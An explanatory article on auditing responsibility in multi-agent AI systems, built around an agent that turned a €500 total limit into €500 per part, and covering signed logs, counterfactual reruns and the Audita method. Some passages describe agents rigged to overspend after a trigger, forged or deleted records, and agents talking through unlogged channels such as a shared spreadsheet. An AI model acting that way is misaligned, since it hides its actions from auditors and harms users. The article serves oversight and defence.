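### Verify them

With the full trail, the auditor checks each signature, recomputes the hash chains and compares them with the outside anchors. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes an audit system that then sorts the messages into three groups: certified, suspect and missing. Only certified messages can be used as evidence against anyone. Missing messages make the result less certain, so the system reports a range of possible responsibility instead of a single score.

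Du and Chen tested this with forged and deleted records. Without signatures and seals, forged entries made an innocent party look responsible in all 450 trials, but the same forgeries had no effect when signatures were in place. Deleting signed entries widened the range, but it always contained the correct answer, and the system flagged each deletion and identified the missing message's author.

The bare logs can't be verified cryptographically, but the auditor can compare A's copy of the order with B's. If both contain "each", the auditor can reasonably accept that the original order did too, since A had a reason to change the word and didn't. If A's copy contains "in total", the auditor can't tell from the logs which copy is correct.

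The Hearsay study showed that an entry can have a valid signature even if it was false when the software wrote it, so the auditor still needs the other company's copy.

### Join them

In the bare logs, only B's entries connect A's message to C's charge. If B withholds them, the auditor can't tell whether the two are related. In the full trail, all three companies recorded the same order number and trace identifier, and the auditor can work out the sequence of events from the messages between them, even though C's clock was slow.

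Sometimes the only evidence left is a text that several agents wrote together. Nian and colleagues report on a method that embeds a faint statistical signal in each agent's writing, so that an auditor with the right keys can work out which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it reached 21.5 to 24.5%, which is far too low for assigning blame, although other methods reached at most 4.2%. The method would also not help with the disputed order, because a single word such as "each" is too short to carry a statistical signal.

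### Test the rules

The auditor now marks each rule as kept, broken or undecidable.

| Rule | Bare protocol log | Full audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| The user pays at most €500 in total | Undecidable | Broken |
| A's order stays within the user's limit | Undecidable | Broken |
| B pays at most €500 for each part | Kept | Kept |
| C charges the amount B requested | Kept | Kept |

The audit report has to list the rules that can't be checked from the logs alone and the missing field, which here is the user's limit. Otherwise, a careless auditor might see no broken rule in the logs and report that everyone complied.

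The limit is also a permission. Wang and colleagues count an agent log as covering permissions only if it records the permission that determined whether the action was allowed.

The choice of rules can decide who is blamed. Du and Chen kept the facts of their test incidents fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, and the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of the incidents. An auditor who applies only the third rule clears everyone, so auditors should state which rule they used for each finding.

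### Find the step that made the difference

Knowing that A broke a rule does not establish that the breach caused the overspending. For that, the auditor can use a counterfactual test, which asks whether changing one step would have avoided the failure. Let $Y = 1$ mean that the user was overcharged. If an agent did $x$ and should have done $x'$, the step made the difference when

$$Y(x) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Y(x') = 0$$

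To apply the test, the auditor replaces "each" with "in total" in A's message and reruns everything that followed, using a dummy payment tool so that the rerun doesn't charge the user again. This time B's program compares €5,000 with €500 and stops, so A's message changed the outcome.

An auditor with only the logs could run the same test but would have no grounds for choosing "in total" as the correction, because the original message would have been right if the user had allowed €5,000.

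Language models can also act differently from one run to the next, so a single rerun is weak evidence of what caused a failure. Suppose B's agent overspends in 98 of 100 reruns with the original message and in 2 of 100 with the corrected one. This drop of 96 percentage points is strong evidence that the error in the message led to the overspending.

The test identifies more steps than people would normally blame. The user would also not have been overcharged if C had refused the payment, so C's charge was necessary for the harm too. The auditor therefore needs the results of the rule tests, which show that C broke no rule.

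#### When two steps cause the failure together

Suppose B's software also wrongly treated every spending limit as a limit per part. Either this fault or A's message would then be enough to let B spend €5,000, so an auditor who corrects only one at a time would find neither company responsible.

Changing both steps together prevents the overspending. Du and Chen use an established theory of causation to grade such cases:

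$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

Here $X$ is a smallest set of steps that must change together, and $W$ is the set of other steps that must stay as they were for the change to work. With two faulty steps and nothing to hold fixed, A and B each get $1/2$. In the original order, changing A's message is enough, so A gets 1.

These grades do not determine how much each party should pay. Suppose instead that B's software worked, but the contract required B to ask the user before any payment above €1,000 and B did not. A correct message from A would have prevented the charge. Asking the user would also have prevented it if the user had refused. A and B would each get a grade of 1, which would not determine how to divide the €4,500 excess.

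Some suspicious steps have no effect. If B had sent a second payment request that C rejected, that request might look bad in the log but would have contributed nothing to the €5,000. Audita removes such steps before it runs the counterfactual test.

### How well software can find the step

A person can find the step by hand in eight log entries, but an agent's log can contain thousands. The usual starting point for automatic methods is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Yin and colleagues with 184 records of failed multi-agent tasks, each labeled with the agent responsible and the decisive step. According to Du and Chen, the best methods in the original study identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

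Du and Chen repeated the test in 2026 with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. They also tried a reduced version of Audita, because nobody can rerun the benchmark's failures.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole log at once | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| Model reads one step at a time | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| Model repeatedly halves the log to narrow down the step | 41.8% | 33.7% |
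| Audita without reruns or signatures | 40.8% | 32.1% |

The step scores are about twice the published figure. With 184 records, that gap is too large to be chance, so it probably reflects a different model or way of scoring. Newer models may score even higher. But a method that names the wrong agent about half the time can only suggest where an auditor should look first. AgentTrace's 94.9%, mentioned earlier, is not comparable because it came from synthetic failures with one planted mistake each.

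Later methods use more than a finished log. AgenTracer (2025) trains a model for the task by inserting faults into runs and replaying them. CausalFlow (2026) changes individual steps and checks whether the change repairs the failure. This gives better evidence when a rerun is possible, but it has the problem with joint causes described above.

The labels have a similar weakness, because each record is labelled with only one culprit. In 58.7% of the Who&When records, Du and Chen found a verifier or orchestrator (an agent that directs the others) that stayed silent through the decisive error and was not the labelled culprit. They identified these agents by their role names, so some may not have had a duty to intervene. Still, a method could be marked wrong for identifying an agent that shared the fault.

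### What Audita certifies

Audita tries to solve both problems by combining signed records with a test for joint causes. Each message includes its author, its content, the hashes of the messages it acts on, its intended effect and a signature. The system follows the hashes back from the harm, discards messages whose intended effects never happened, grades the remaining causes and confirms those causes by rerunning the events. It reports on each party under four headings taken from negligence law: duty, breach, causation and harm.

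Its guarantees depend on three assumptions, and the disputed order would strain all of them.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the order |
|---|---|
| The auditor can rerun the system exactly | A rents its model, so reruns give only statistical evidence |
| Agents influence one another only through recorded messages | A's assistant leaves a comment in a shared spreadsheet |
| Nobody has stolen a signing key | A thief signs an order as A, and A appears responsible |

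Du and Chen prove that, if the assumptions hold, an agent that fulfilled its registered duties is never found at fault, even when other parties conspire against it. They also prove, under the same assumptions, that destroying evidence cannot produce a clean acquittal.

The first guarantee holds even when conspirators make an innocent party a genuine cause of the failure. For example, A could program its assistant to overspend only after B sends a routine price list. Without the price list, the assistant would not overspend, so B's message is one of the causes. In 600 simulated incidents of this kind, Audita gave the innocent party the highest grade for causation every time but never found it at fault.

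#### The test results

Du and Chen compared Audita with other methods on a group of language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems. Each score is the distance between the reported and the true responsibility, so lower scores are better.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model names the culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which divide responsibility by each agent's average contribution | 0.223 |
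| Audita without its duty rules | 0.408 |
| Audita without access to the correct answers | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 failures, the agent that made the error shared responsibility with an aggregator, whose job was to combine the other agents' answers. (Du and Chen report a range of 95–98% across their three test sets, but by their own counts the figure for one set is 91%.) A method that holds only one agent responsible could not get these cases fully right.

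The comparison favours Audita, because Du and Chen defined true responsibility with the same theory and duties that Audita uses. Without the duty rules, Audita scored no better than the method of changing one step at a time. With the smallest model tested, Shapley values were more accurate than Audita, scoring 0.041 compared with 0.111 (lower is better). All the evidence comes from experiments and simulations, not from companies in a real dispute.

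In 300 simulated accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita blamed nobody, but the language models named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. A should therefore not give a model the three logs and ask who was to blame. It would be safer to ask whether a particular message stayed within a particular limit, then check the answer.

Audita also slows down as the number of candidate causes grows, because each extra candidate doubles the computation. It can handle about eight candidates in one second, which is enough for the disputed order, but a busy system would need a way to narrow them down first.

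### Can a complete record settle every case?

Du and Chen also prove an impossibility result for auditors who judge each agent only by its own recorded messages and the inputs it acted on. If agents can follow all their duties and still make mistakes, no standard lets such an auditor catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm without ever condemning an agent that followed all its duties.

The theorem rests on two premises, and neither always holds in a system with logs and a fixed protocol.

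The first premise, that a dutiful agent can still be wrong, fails for a rule such as "the order must not exceed the signed limit", because exceeding the limit is itself a breach. A program can catch every such breach by comparing the order with the limit. The premise does hold for matters of judgement, where B's agent might follow every instruction and still choose a supplier whose parts are faulty.

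The second premise is that the auditor sees only the record. In practice, someone can inspect the faulty parts or ask the user what they meant. This may show that an agent was wrong, though not necessarily that it was careless.

Typed limits also allow some honest mistakes, since a user can confirm a misread limit without noticing the error. Even with the original conversation, an auditor might struggle to decide who was at fault. The theorem therefore restricts what an audit can prove from records alone, but that is not a reason to omit the user's limit from those records.

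### Assign responsibility

The auditor can now separate three kinds of responsibility that people often confuse.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal: would a different action have prevented the overcharge? | Yes, a correct order | Yes, no payment request | Yes, no charge |
| Contractual: did the company keep its promises? | No, it exceeded the user's limit | Yes, it followed A's order | Yes, it charged the requested sum |
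| Legal: might it have to pay? | Probably, if the user's claim succeeds | Only if it should have questioned the order | Possibly, under payment law |

Contracts can change the middle row. If B had promised to seek approval above €1,000, it would have broken that promise even though A made the original mistake. A might also have a claim against its model provider, although many model providers' contracts probably limit what they have to pay.

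A company can be legally responsible even if it did nothing wrong. Under the EU's payment services directive, for example, a payment provider may have to refund an unauthorised payment without being at fault. Whether this payment was unauthorised depends on the authority the user gave A's assistant, which is a question for lawyers. The amount of the loss is also uncertain, since the user may be able to return the parts. Du and Chen therefore present Audita's findings as evidence for human and legal judgement, not as a way to divide liability.

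#### The two verdicts

In Nian and colleagues' five-part form, the two audits end like this.

| Part of the verdict | Bare protocol log | Full audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A charge of €5,000 | The same |
| Context | One visible payment, with retries and approvals unknown | One attempt, which passed B's check and needed no approval |
| Was the limit of €500 in total kept? | Undecidable | No |
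| Responsibility | The chain stops at A | A's assistant changed the limit when it handed the order to B |
| Integrity | None, though A's and B's copies may agree | Signed messages, receipts and outside anchors |

With only bare logs, A can claim that the user allowed €5,000, and the user has to find other evidence to dispute this. The full trail includes the user's own signature, which contradicts the claim.

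Most of the difference comes from the recorded limit. If A had kept only that field in an ordinary, unsigned log and hadn't disputed it, the auditor would have reached the same finding about the overspending. Signatures and anchors become necessary when a company changes its account of what happened. A company that can't afford the full trail should therefore start by recording what its users allowed.

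### A checklist for judging a system

Before anything goes wrong, a buyer or regulator may want to know whether such an audit would work. Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card with six questions that the makers of an agent system should answer publicly. The first six rows below follow the card, with tests adapted to the disputed order. The last three cover work that involves more than one company.

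| Question | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | A sample payment record that includes the amount and the payer |
| Which phases does it cover? | Records of a refused payment, a retry, and an approval that was skipped |
| Which rules can a program check? | A list of rules, with the fields each one needs |
| How far back does responsibility go? | The full chain from one payment to the user who allowed it |
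| What protects the records? | The names of those who hold the keys, and of any outsider with a copy |
| What happens if logs are missing? | A test in which one company's log is unavailable |
| Can the companies join their records? | One order number that appears in all three logs |
| Could agents communicate elsewhere? | A list of the files, tools and memory they share |
| Can someone rerun a disputed step? | The saved model version and prompt, and a dummy payment tool |

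Nian and colleagues filled in part of the card for Aegis. Aegis's records are signed and chained, but they identify only the agent that made the call and part of the chain behind it. Aegis also cannot recover missing logs. If B used Aegis, the auditor would have strong evidence of the €5,000 payment request but might still be unable to trace it to the user.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills for incident response, and the companies can use one to test their answers. A sends a test order that deliberately changes "in total" to "each", and all three companies give their records to someone who doesn't know about the change. If that person can't find the handoff where the limit changed, the system isn't ready for a real dispute.
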